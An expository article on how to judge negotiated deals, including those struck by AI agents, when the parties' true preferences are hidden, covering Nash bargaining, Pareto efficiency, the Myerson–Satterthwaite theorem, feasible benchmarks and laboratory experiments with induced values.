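# Evaluating Deal Quality Without Access to Either Party's True Preferences

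## What makes a deal good, and why that depends on hidden preferences

In a negotiation, parties with different interests look for terms that each will accept, such as the price of a used car, the wages in a union contract or the tariffs between states. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave this already classical economic problem the mathematical form from which modern bargaining theory starts. People have long had others bargain for them, and that representative may now be an AI system. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of such systems in supply chains, notes that firms can use them to negotiate with suppliers that would not be worth approaching individually. The effects of good bargaining and of systematic mistakes then multiply across many contracts.

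Judging how well an AI system bargains requires telling good deals from bad ones. This is hard because a deal is good or bad for a particular party, depending on what that party wanted, and an outside evaluator seldom knows what that was. Negotiation teachers have not settled on a method either. Smolinski and Xiong (2020), in *In Search of Master Negotiators*, find no general consensus on how to evaluate a negotiator's performance. They add that measures such as efficiency are useful only in "scoreable negotiation simulations", exercises in which the organiser has fixed beforehand what each outcome is worth to each side.

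The agent is whoever negotiates on another's behalf, here usually an AI system. The principal is the person or firm that the agent represents and that bears the result of the negotiation. The counterparty is the other side.

### Utility, reservation values and surplus

Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome, and the party's own preferences define it. Nash took the construction from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the numbers from choices between gambles. If someone likes a certain Buick exactly as much as a coin toss between a Cadillac and no car at all, then the utility of the Buick lies halfway between the other two. In general the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

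u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

This leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash set the zero at the outcome where the parties make no deal, but the unit is still arbitrary, so a utility of 12 for one person and 5 for another does not mean that the first gained more. If each extra dollar matters about equally to a party over the sums at stake, dollars can serve as that party's utility. The example below assumes that they do.

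A buyer and a seller agree on a price of $500 for a machine, with late delivery. On those terms, the buyer would have paid up to $700 and the seller would have taken as little as $450. These limits are their reservation values, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. Any price from $450 to $700 leaves neither side worse off than no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit had been below the seller's, the zone would have been empty and the right outcome would have been no deal.

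Surplus is the gain from making a deal rather than no deal. Suppose the buyer would pay at most $700 and the seller would accept no less than $450. At a price of $500, the buyer's surplus is 700 − 500 = $200 and the seller's is 500 − 450 = $50, for a total of $250. The price affects how the two sides split this total but doesn't change its size.

### Efficiency

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it would benefit one party without hurting the other. When price is the only issue, any agreement inside the zone is efficient, since a lower price hurts the seller and a higher one hurts the buyer. A deal can be inefficient when the parties also negotiate a second issue, such as the delivery date.

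Suppose early delivery is worth $120 more to the buyer than late delivery and costs the seller $50 more. The buyer would then pay up to $820 for a machine that comes early, and the seller would need at least $500. If they switch from late delivery at $500 to early delivery at $585, the buyer gains 820 − 585 = $235 and the seller gains 585 − 500 = $85, so each is $35 better off than before. Any early-delivery price between $550 and $620 would have been better for both of them than the original deal. That deal was therefore inefficient, and it wasted $70 of possible surplus.

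If early delivery were worth only $30 to the buyer and everything else were unchanged, the same $500 deal would be efficient. The seller would still want at least $50 extra to deliver early, but the buyer would pay at most $30, so no price would make the switch attractive to both. Whether the deal is efficient therefore depends on how much the buyer values early delivery, which the buyer may never have mentioned.

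### Two rules of fairness

Efficiency does not determine how the two sides should divide the surplus. The simplest rule is to split it equally. With late delivery and limits of $700 and $450, that means a price of $575, which gives each side a gain of $125.

The other rule is the Nash solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. For late delivery at price p, that product is (700 − p)(p − 450), which is 10,000 at the agreed $500 and reaches its maximum of 15,625 at $575. The two rules agree here because, as Nash himself explained, his solution gives both sides the same money profit when money serves as utility for both.

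Nash set down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only maximizing the product meets them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists them in their modern form. The solution must be Pareto-efficient, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and stay the same when someone rescales a party's utility numbers. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they must also still choose it when some of the other options drop out. Kıbrıs adds that one can read the result as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. An evaluator who uses it as a standard of fairness is reading it the second way.

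The two rules differ once money stops being a good measure. Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given a table of what each object is worth to each of them, the solution is for Bill to trade everything but the box for everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Because the units are arbitrary, the gains can't be split equally, but their product can still be maximized.

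The Nash solution also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2 if both sides are neutral towards risk. If the candidate is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3, which favours the Union. Doubling the Union's utility numbers doesn't change the solution. In the sale of the machine, if the seller's utility were the square root of the money gained, the Nash price for late delivery would drop from $575 to about $533.

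All of this assumes the utilities are known. Nash explicitly assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and an outsider needs the same knowledge of both bargainers to apply either rule.

### One transcript, four verdicts

Suppose the evaluator has a complete transcript of the sale, which ended at $500 with late delivery, and neither side disclosed its limit. The buyer's limit could be $700 and the seller's $450, in which case the buyer gains $200 and the seller $50. The limits could also be $520 and $300, since $500 lies between them too, and then the buyer gains $20 and the seller $200. The price that splits the gains equally is $575 in the first case and $410 in the second, so the buyer paid either $75 less than an equal split or $90 more.

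The value of early delivery can vary independently of these limits, which gives four cases. Early delivery costs the seller an extra $50 in all of them.

| Buyer's limit, late delivery | Seller's limit, late delivery | Extra value of early delivery to buyer | Gains at $500, buyer : seller | Is the $500 deal efficient? | Efficient deal with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $450 | $120 | 200 : 50 | No | Early, $660 |
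| $700 | $450 | $30 | 200 : 50 | Yes | Late, $575 |
| $520 | $300 | $120 | 20 : 200 | No | Early, $495 |
| $520 | $300 | $30 | 20 : 200 | Yes | Late, $410 |

The offers, messages and final terms could be identical in every row, so neither a person nor a language model could recover the missing column entries by reading the transcript more closely. Bargaining theory addresses how much we can still conclude without them.

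### Deal rate, discounts and market prices

Evaluators often fall back on what they can observe, and the easiest thing to count is how often an agent closes a deal. But an agent can raise that rate by conceding more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested thirteen language models, most of them leading systems at the time, in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. They note that negotiation lacks the kind of built-in verifier that mathematics and code have, so they set the counterparty's hidden limit themselves and computed the share of the surplus each model won. Among the models that closed at least 97% of the feasible deals, the average share ranged from 0.522 to 0.694, and the model with the highest deal rate, 99.9%, had the lowest share. A crude script that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every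 offer also closed 99.9% of the deals, but it won only 0.387 of the surplus.

Ending a negotiation without a deal can also be the right outcome. Larsen (2019), in *The losses from failed negotiations*, studied bargaining over used cars at American wholesale auctions, where about 35% of negotiations end without a sale. Larsen estimates that 17–24% of all negotiations fail even though some price would have benefited both sides. In the remaining failures, 11–18% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car less than the seller did, so both were right to walk away. The raw failure rate includes both kinds, and Larsen could separate them only by estimating the dealers' private valuations, which the auction houses do not record.

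The discount from the asking price concerns the terms of a deal, but it depends on a number that the seller's side chooses. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let AI agents trade the belongings of 69 of its employees in several parallel versions of a market. In one version, an agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and agreed to sell it for $65 after several buyers had bid. In another, an agent listed the same ruby at $40 and agreed to sell it for $35. Measured against the asking price, the buyer who paid $65 did badly and the buyer who paid $35 did well. If the second agent had first asked for $70, the buyer who paid $35 would have received a discount of half the asking price but been no better off. Similarly, an asking price of $600 for the machine would make the discount $100 in all four rows of the table.

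Comparison with a market price avoids this problem, because neither party sets the market price alone. It can also be informative, since a buyer who could get an identical machine elsewhere for $510, at no extra trouble, has no reason to pay more. But people often value a thing at far more or less than its usual price, which is why they trade at all. The cars in Larsen's data tend to sell for $6,000 to $10,000, and Larsen estimates the potential gains from trade for the average car at $2,400 to $5,000. With such a wide gap between what the buyer would pay and what the seller would take, a sale at the market price might split the surplus evenly or give nearly all of it to one side. We also could not tell from the machine's market price whether this particular buyer needed it early.

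### Instructions and preferences

So far the buyer and the seller have bargained for themselves, and each at least knew what the deal was worth to them. Delegating to an agent adds a second gap in knowledge, because the agent knows only what its principal told it and what it can guess. It may therefore follow its instructions well and still serve its principal badly.

Suppose the buyer of the machine tells an agent to pay no more than $550 but forgets to say that early delivery would be worth another $120. The agent comes back with a price of $500 and late delivery. The price is $50 under the limit, but the agent has missed a deal that would have left the buyer $35 better off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats how well an agent advances its principal's economic interests as the central question, and distinguishes several ways the agent can affect them. It can create value, as switching to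 early delivery would have done, or transfer value to the counterparty, for example by paying $540 when $500 would have been enough. It can also destroy value, through delay or by accepting terms worse than no deal. An evaluator with only the instructions and the transcript can check whether the agent obeyed, but not whether it created, transferred or destroyed value for the principal.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, illustrate the same problem with a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. This happens because the traveller didn't say everything that mattered, not because the agent has interests of its own. To see how much people leave out, they had 267 participants choose between lotteries thirteen times, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make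 thirteen similar choices. An agent given the written instructions predicted 71% of the later choices, and an agent given the record of earlier choices predicted 74%. Two earlier choices were enough for an agent to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

The three-point difference is small, and some of the misses may be due to people choosing inconsistently. More telling, agents that followed instructions written by an AI did about as well as agents with the full record of choices. Written instructions can apparently convey the information, but people have trouble putting it into words. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the more accurate one only about half the time.

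Lotteries are a simple case, and preferences over ordinary goods do not seem easier to infer. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked with an AI system for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and AI agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they served, and much less because of how they traded. In an earlier market for belongings, where interviews took less than ten minutes and nobody approved the deals, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had inferred his taste correctly but did not know how much he would value a second one.

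The gap is also wider for some people than for others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) find that people differ significantly in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own objective. Two principals with identical preferences and the same AI model may therefore get different deals, and an evaluator who sees only the deals cannot tell whether the model or the instructions caused the difference.

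### Ways round the missing preferences

A score for a deal should ultimately reflect the parties' actual preferences, which are the ground truth. Researchers have several ways to work without direct access to them. Experimenters can create preferences, which economists call induced values, by paying participants according to a set schedule. The designer of a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, can specify what both sides want and have the systems negotiate on that basis. Evaluators can use a simulated principal, a model or script that stands in for an absent person, to supply judgements. They can also ask the real principals for their subjective value: how they feel about the deal, the process, themselves and the relationship. With enough records of real bargaining, economists can estimate hidden values from the offers people made and refused. Often they can estimate only bounds, a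 range that must contain the true value if certain assumptions hold. Finally, a counterfactual audit reruns or pairs negotiations with one thing changed, such as the agent, and compares the resulting deals.

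## What bargaining theory says can be judged without the parties' utilities

### What one closed deal reveals

Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over price alone and agree on p. Let v be the buyer's reservation value and c the seller's. If both acted rationally, v is at least p and c is at most p. It follows that v is at least as high as c, so the sale made sense and, with price as the only issue, the deal is efficient. But the price says nothing about who got the better of it. The buyer's share of the surplus is

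(v − p) / (v − c)

and this can be anything from 0 to 1. To produce any share s, pick a surplus T and set v = p + sT and c = p − (1 − s)T. The buyer then gains sT, the seller gains (1 − s)T, and both are right to accept p. The two pairs of limits considered earlier for the $500 machine are examples: one gave the buyer 80% of the surplus and the other about 9%. The size of the surplus is just as open as its division.

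The earlier offers add little information about either party's limit. A buyer who offered $480 before paying $500 was willing to pay $480, but the final price already implied that. A seller who turned down $480 and kept negotiating may have been holding out for more, so the refusal does not reveal the seller's limit either.

Failed negotiations are even harder to judge. If a seller asks $520, refuses a last offer of $480 and leaves, the seller's limit lies between $480 and $520. The buyer's limit is at least $480 and could be far higher. They may have missed a large gain or none at all. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets*, faced this problem in 12,012 negotiations on eBay. Assuming only that people accept and reject offers rationally, they could not rule out that in every negotiation the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. To learn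 more, they had to add assumptions about how people's offers relate to how much they value the item.

When an agent bargains for a principal, even v ≥ p may not hold, because the agent may have accepted a price the principal would have refused.

### Verdicts that survive a change of scale

Even an evaluator who had both parties' utility numbers would be limited in how to use them. The unit of each scale is arbitrary, so a sound verdict should not change when one party's numbers are multiplied by three. The table shows the gains from four possible deals before and after tripling the seller's numbers, which leaves the preferences unchanged.

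| Deal | Gains, buyer : seller | Sum | Product | Gains with seller's numbers tripled | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 : 4 | 14 | 40 | 10 : 12 | 22 | 120 |
| B | 6 : 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 : 18 | 24 | 108 |
| C | 3 : 9 | 12 | 27 | 3 : 27 | 30 | 81 |
| D | 5 : 3 | 8 | 15 | 5 : 9 | 14 | 45 |

On either scale, deals A, B and C are efficient and D is inefficient, because both parties prefer B to D. The Nash solution is also A on both scales, because tripling one party's gains triples every product of gains and so keeps the products in the same order. But the change of scale does affect which deal has the largest sum, from A to C, and which comes closest to equal gains, from B to A. So an evaluator who adds up the parties' utilities, or checks whether they gained equally, has assumed an exchange rate between the two scales that can't be derived from their preferences.

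Pareto efficiency requires the least information to judge, because it depends only on how each party ranks the deals. An evaluator can therefore, in principle, expose an inefficient deal by offering both parties an alternative, without any utility numbers. The Nash solution also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk, as in the earlier tariff example.

Economists usually avoid the arbitrary unit by measuring gains in money. Reservation values are in dollars, so v − c is too, whatever scale anyone uses for utility. *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič, 2017) states the convention behind this, which is that one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to everyone. This includes the earlier assumption that every extra dollar matters equally to a party, which makes the party risk-neutral and its willingness to pay independent of its wealth. It also means that a dollar counts the same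 whoever receives it.

These assumptions are mild for two firms trading spare parts. They are much stronger for a tenant bargaining over rent, because the most they will pay may reflect a small income rather than a weak need for the flat. The total gain in dollars still shows whether those who gain from a change could pay those who lose and remain better off. Whether $50 to the tenant is worth the same as $50 to the landlord is an ethical question that bargaining data cannot answer.

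### Why asking both sides fails

Myerson's *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a mediator asks the parties for their hidden values. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each value has a probability of one half, independent of the other party's value, and each party knows only its own. The mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's answer is higher than the seller's, and sets the price halfway between the two answers.

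A seller whose true value is $0 and who expects the buyer to be honest can gain by lying. If the seller is honest, the price will be $50 or $10, for an expected profit of $30. If the seller claims $80, the $20 buyer won't buy, but the $100 buyer will pay $90, so the expected profit is $45. A buyer whose true value is $100 has the same reason to claim $20.

In one equilibrium of this game (a pattern in which neither party can gain by changing only its own behaviour), the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. An evaluator who trusted these answers would make two kinds of error. When the seller's true value is $0 and the buyer's is $100, the object sells for $90. The evaluator would conclude that each side gained $10, an equal split, although the seller gained $90. When the true values are $0 and $20, there is no sale. The evaluator would conclude that this was right, although the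 parties lost $20 of surplus.

This temptation exists because the answers affect the price. An evaluator can remove that motive by waiting until the deal has closed to ask, but a party that expects to bargain with the same counterparty again still has reason to hide how much it would have paid.

The mediator can make honesty worthwhile, but only by giving up some sales. Call the $80 seller and the $20 buyer tough, since they accept fewer prices. Let q be the probability that the mediator allows a sale when exactly one party claims to be tough, and let y be the profit that the other party then makes. The $0 seller will be honest if

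½·q·y + ½·50 ≥ ½·q·(100 − y)

where the left side is the expected profit from honesty and the right side is the expected profit from claiming $80. A $20 buyer will not pay more than $20, so y can be at most 20, and q can then be at most 5/6. The mediator must therefore block one in six of these sales at random, so that pretending to be tough carries a cost. As a result, one meeting in twelve ends without a sale that would have benefited both parties.

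A cleverer procedure would not avoid this. Suppose the parties reach an equilibrium under some bargaining procedure, possibly by bluffing. A mediator could instead ask them for their true values and carry out each party's strategy, including any bluffs, on its behalf. Neither party could gain by lying to the mediator, because the same gain would have been available by bargaining differently in the original procedure, and in equilibrium there is no such gain. A procedure with honest reporting can therefore reach any equilibrium outcome that another procedure can. This is the revelation principle, and it lets theorists prove what no form of bargaining can do by studying only honest reporting.

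### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure could eliminate the loss in this example. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and a single indivisible object. Each party knows its own value and regards the other's as random. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so either party may value the object more. Both parties are risk-neutral, and how much they value the object does not depend on how much money they have. Each can refuse to take part if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when v exceeds c.

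The reason is that buyers and sellers must be given enough profit to make them report their values honestly, and efficient trade does not produce enough money to cover it. A buyer with a slightly higher value can imitate one with a slightly lower value, getting the object with the same probability and for the same expected payment while valuing it a little more. To discourage this, the procedure must let the buyer's expected profit rise with the buyer's value v, at a rate equal to the probability of getting the object.

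Now let both values be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose that a sale takes place whenever v exceeds c. A buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, so that buyer's expected profit must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same argument a seller with value c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the parties must receive 1/3 on average, but the sales create an average surplus of only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. In general the missing amount is

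∫ (1 − F(t))·G(t) dt

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest, where F(t) is the probability that the buyer's value is at most t and G(t) is the same for the seller. It is positive whenever the two ranges overlap.

The impossibility result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. A fixed price of 2, which either party may decline, produces every worthwhile sale and no others. If the values can also fall anywhere in between, even with a very small probability, full efficiency becomes impossible, although the fixed price would still capture nearly all of the surplus. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money and find that efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or the effects of wealth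 are large enough. The impossibility result therefore depends partly on the same simplification that lets an evaluator add up gains in dollars.

### The best that two honest bargainers could do

No procedure can be fully efficient, but we can calculate how close one can come. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that among the pairs who trade, v must exceed c by at least 1/2 on average, whatever the rules of bargaining. If every pair with v above c traded, the average difference would be only 1/3. Raising the average to 1/2 means giving up some sales, and giving up those with the smallest gains loses the least. If only pairs whose v exceeds c by at least t trade, the average difference is t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4.

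The best feasible procedure therefore trades only when v − c is at least 1/4. In the unit square of possible values, these pairs form a right triangle with legs of 3/4, so the probability of a sale is ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32. The table compares this procedure with full information and with a much simpler procedure, a fixed price of 1/2 that each party can take or leave. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) analyses the simpler procedure.

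| Procedure | When a sale occurs | Probability of a sale | Expected surplus | Share of full-information surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | v > c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best feasible | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 27/32, about 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | c < 1/2 < v | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |

The best feasible procedure loses 7/16 of the worthwhile sales but only 5/32 of the surplus, because the sales it loses are the ones that would have produced the least surplus.

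A familiar kind of bargaining can reach this optimum. The parties name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with limit c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, at least in the range of values where a sale is possible. If the scale runs from $0 to $1,000, a seller with a limit of $400 asks about $517 and a buyer with a limit of $600 bids about $483. They don't trade, although a sale would have created $200 of surplus. Each shaded its price by the amount that served it best on average, given what it could know about the other, so neither made a mistake.

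Real bargainers may do worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that the same procedure has infinitely many other equilibria, some of which produce no surplus.

Over many negotiations, even a pair that plays the optimal equilibrium captures only 84% of the surplus possible under full information. To an evaluator who uses that benchmark, the pair will seem to have missed 44% of the deals it should have made. No change in skill or procedure could have recovered the lost surplus without an outside subsidy or some way of learning the other side's value. If another pair scores 75%, about 16 points of its 25-point shortfall were unavoidable, and only 9 reflect a worse procedure or worse play.

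The comparison works only over many negotiations. The $600 buyer and the $400 seller would have traded at a fixed price of $500, but that rule would prevent other trades. For example, a buyer with a limit of $950 and a seller with a limit of $550 trade in the optimal equilibrium but not at a fixed price of $500. The feasible benchmark can therefore be used to evaluate a way of bargaining, but not to judge whether a single failure was excusable.

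### Before, during and after

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. The concepts differ in when they measure welfare and in whether they account for people needing a reason to be honest. The ex ante stage is before anyone knows even their own value. At the interim stage, each party knows its own value but not the other's, as in real negotiations. At the ex post stage, everything is known.

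Myerson's example with the mediator shows that a procedure can be efficient at one stage and inefficient at another. The procedure with q = 5/6 and y = $20 gives each party an expected profit of $16.67 ex ante, and no other feasible procedure can improve on that for both. But an $80 seller never profits from it, since that seller's price is always $80. A different procedure, with q = 1/2 and y = 0, gives an $80 seller $5 and a $0 seller $25. Each party's expected profit ex ante is only $15, and a worthwhile sale is missed in a quarter of all meetings, compared with a twelfth under the first procedure. Yet the second procedure is efficient at the interim stage, because every feasible alternative would leave at least one type of buyer or seller worse off. Myerson's extension of the Nash solution to private values also selects it.

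An evaluator who counts total surplus will therefore prefer the first procedure, while one who applies Nash's idea of fairness to people who already know their own values will prefer the second. A negotiator who held out for the second procedure on behalf of the $80 seller would have served that seller well, even though the average surplus fell.

Theorists disagree about whether an ex post standard of efficiency should still include incentives. According to Čopič, Holmstrom and Myerson saw no use for one that does, because once everything is public nobody has anything left to hide, and ordinary Pareto efficiency applies. Čopič objects that a rule people would not follow honestly is not a real alternative to one they would. This objection is more relevant to evaluating negotiators, because the full-information ideal was never among their options. Comparing a deal with that ideal is still useful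 for measuring how much value went unrealised.

The unavoidable shortfall depends on how the values are distributed. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any independent distributions of non-negative values, the best feasible procedure captures at least half of the full-information surplus, and for some distributions it can capture barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share lay between about 32% and 74%. So if bargainers realise 40% of the possible surplus over many negotiations, a better procedure must exist for them, provided the other assumptions hold. If they realise 60%, the evaluator needs the distributions to tell whether any of the missing 40% was attainable. The unavoidable shortfall appears to be small in at least one real market, as *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020)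 estimates it at only $9–59 per used car.

### What the feasible benchmark takes for granted

The feasible benchmark is fairer to negotiators than full information, but it assumes they have common knowledge of how values are distributed. In the uniform example, both parties know that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The seller's formula of 2c/3 + 1/4 is right only under those beliefs. The economist Robert Wilson objected to theories that rely on such common knowledge, and Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, start from the same objection, that the field "assumes too much common knowledge of the environment".

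Kang and Vondrák show how much surplus is lost when a procedure doesn't rely on the parties' beliefs about each other. A party facing a fixed price needs no such beliefs, because it accepts if the price is better than its limit and declines if not. Kang and Vondrák cite an earlier result that fixed prices are essentially the only procedures in which honesty is best whatever the other party does and the buyer's payment always equals the seller's receipts. In the uniform case, such a price yields 75% of the full-information surplus, against 84% for the best procedure that relies on correct beliefs. The bargainers who scored 75% earlier therefore matched the fixed-price benchmark and fell 9 points short of the other. Which benchmark is fair to them depends on how much they could have known about their counterparties, and a transcript seldom shows that.

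Someone still has to choose the fixed price. Kang and Vondrák prove that if both parties' values come from the same distribution, the best price is the mean of that distribution, and that this price always secures at least half of the full-information surplus. Knowing the mean takes far less information than knowing the whole distribution, but it still requires some knowledge of the values the parties keep hidden.

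The assumption that the two values are independent is also open to question. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, see no reason to prefer it as more realistic, and remark that exact independence would be an extraordinary coincidence. Related values can change the theory's conclusions drastically. In auctions, a seller who knows exactly how the bidders' values are related can make them bet on one another's information, and can sometimes earn as much as if the bidders had no private information. Few people would expect such a scheme to work in practice, since it depends on getting the probabilities exactly right. Still, an evaluator cannot treat independence as a neutral default. Brooks and Du observe that trade between one buyer and one seller has no commonly accepted benchmark model.

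To use the feasible benchmark, an evaluator must therefore know how both sides' values are distributed and have grounds for thinking the negotiators knew it too. In ordinary commerce, this is nearly as hard to find out as the values themselves. It is easy only for someone who assigned the values and told the participants how they were assigned.

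## Experiments that pay people according to assigned values

An experimenter can avoid the problem of hidden values by assigning them. For example, the participant playing the buyer gets a card listing the machine's value as $7.00 if it comes late and $8.20 if it comes early. After the negotiation, the experimenter pays the participant that value minus the agreed price. The seller's card lists costs of $4.50 for late delivery and $5.00 for early delivery. A buyer who prefers more money to less will pay up to $7.00 for the late machine and up to $1.20 more for the early one. Of the four cases that fitted the same transcript earlier, only the first remains (at a hundredth of the scale), so we can tell that late delivery at $5.00 is inefficient.

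### How a payment schedule creates a preference

The economist Vernon Smith worked out the theory behind such cards from 1976 onwards. As Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explains, the experimenter needn't know how much a participant values money. Suppose a buyer can redeem q tokens for R(q) dollars and must pay a price p for each. If u is the buyer's unknown utility for money, the best quantity satisfies

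u′ · (R′(q) − p) = 0

and because u′ is positive, it cancels. The buyer should keep buying until the next token brings in no more than it costs. If the first token pays $5, the second $4 and the third $3, then at a price of $3.50 a rich buyer and a poor one should both stop at two. The same cancellation works across issues. The buyer's card makes early delivery worth $1.20 extra whatever the $1.20 means to its holder.

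Smith denies that this makes the preference artificial. A share in a company is also a piece of paper whose value comes from the claims it gives its owner.

The method works only under certain conditions, which Smith set out in their standard form in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Healy explains each one in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026). Non-satiation means participants always prefer more of the reward to less. Saliency means the reward depends on what they do, in a way they understand. A fee for turning up isn't salient, because a participant receives it however the negotiation goes.

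Dominance requires the reward to outweigh everything else participants might care about in the task, such as the effort of thinking. A buyer who can only break even on a trade has no reason to bother with it, so Smith's market experiments added a commission of five cents per trade. Smith concedes that the problem never fully disappears. The experimenter knows what a deal pays but can't observe how much the participant minded the effort, and so knows only the deal's gross value.

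Privacy means that participants know only their own payoffs, so they can't compare their earnings with anyone else's. Smith also considers this realistic, because people outside the laboratory can't see each other's utilities either. Privacy is harder to maintain in a negotiation than in an auction, because negotiators who can talk can tell each other their payoffs.

### Paying in lottery tickets

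Dollar payments settle how participants rank certain outcomes, but they leave attitudes to risk unknown. These matter because holding out for a better price risks losing the deal, and because the Nash solution depends on them. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Shared information in bargaining*, review an experiment from 1979 in which they tried to remove this unknown. Their participants bargained over 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a fixed prize. With a share p of the tickets and a prize of w dollars, a participant's expected utility is

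p·u(w) + (1 − p)·u(0)

Since the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, we can set u(0) to 0 and u(w) to 1, and the expression reduces to p. Everyone who wants the prize should then maximize their chance of winning it.

Suppose each ticket gives a 1% chance of winning a prize, and a participant can accept 40 tickets now or hold out for 90, with a 50% chance that the talks collapse and the participant gets none. Holding out gives a 45% chance of the prize and accepting gives 40%, so even a risk-averse participant should hold out. If the payoffs were dollars instead of tickets, a participant whose utility is the square root of the money would take the $40, since √40 is about 6.3 and half of √90 is about 4.7.

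The binary lottery method depends on people treating an even chance of a 90% chance as a 45% chance, which they don't reliably do. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) found that binary lotteries were even worse than money at inducing risk-neutral behavior (*Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do even Worse*).

Bargaining theory also failed a test that used lottery payments. The theory predicts that players will split the tickets equally whatever the prizes are, because an equal split maximizes the product of their chances of winning, p(1 − p). In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one player a prize of $20 and the other a prize of $5, and varied who knew both amounts. An equal split of the tickets is worth $10 and $2.50 on average, whereas an equal split of expected money requires 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the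 second. When the player with the $5 prize knew both amounts, many agreements moved towards giving that player 80 tickets. In theory, the lottery had accounted for attitudes to risk, but people who could compare the prizes still cared about the difference.

An evaluator does not need lottery tickets to calculate how many dollars a pair left unclaimed. Applying the Nash solution, or explaining why a pair failed to agree, requires either the tickets or a separate measurement of risk attitudes.

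### Talking first, and bargaining over several things at once

Researchers who assign values can compare real bargainers with the feasible benchmark, which is about 84% of the full-information surplus when values are evenly spread. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley and colleagues (2002) let some pairs with private values communicate before submitting their prices. On average, those pairs beat the benchmark, often because they agreed on a single price and both submitted it.

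Talk alone can't explain this, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit covers every procedure, including ones with conversation. But the limit assumes that each side will bluff whenever bluffing is profitable, so some participants must have passed up a profitable bluff, whether from honesty, good will or a failure to spot it. The values on the participants' cards don't include honesty or good will.

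In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) studied pairs negotiating over three items. On average, only half of the items were worth trading, so each pair had to work out what to trade as well as the price. Participants made and answered offers freely through computers. Some knew nothing about the surplus, some knew only the total, and some knew the surplus on every item. The researchers also let some participants make offers on any bundle of items and required others to price each item separately.

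The following example shows why bundles can help. It is adapted from the paper's case of a semiconductor company and its suppliers, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

| Package | Worth to the company | Cost to the suppliers | Company's offer | Company's gain | Suppliers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 50 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Licence and maintenance | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
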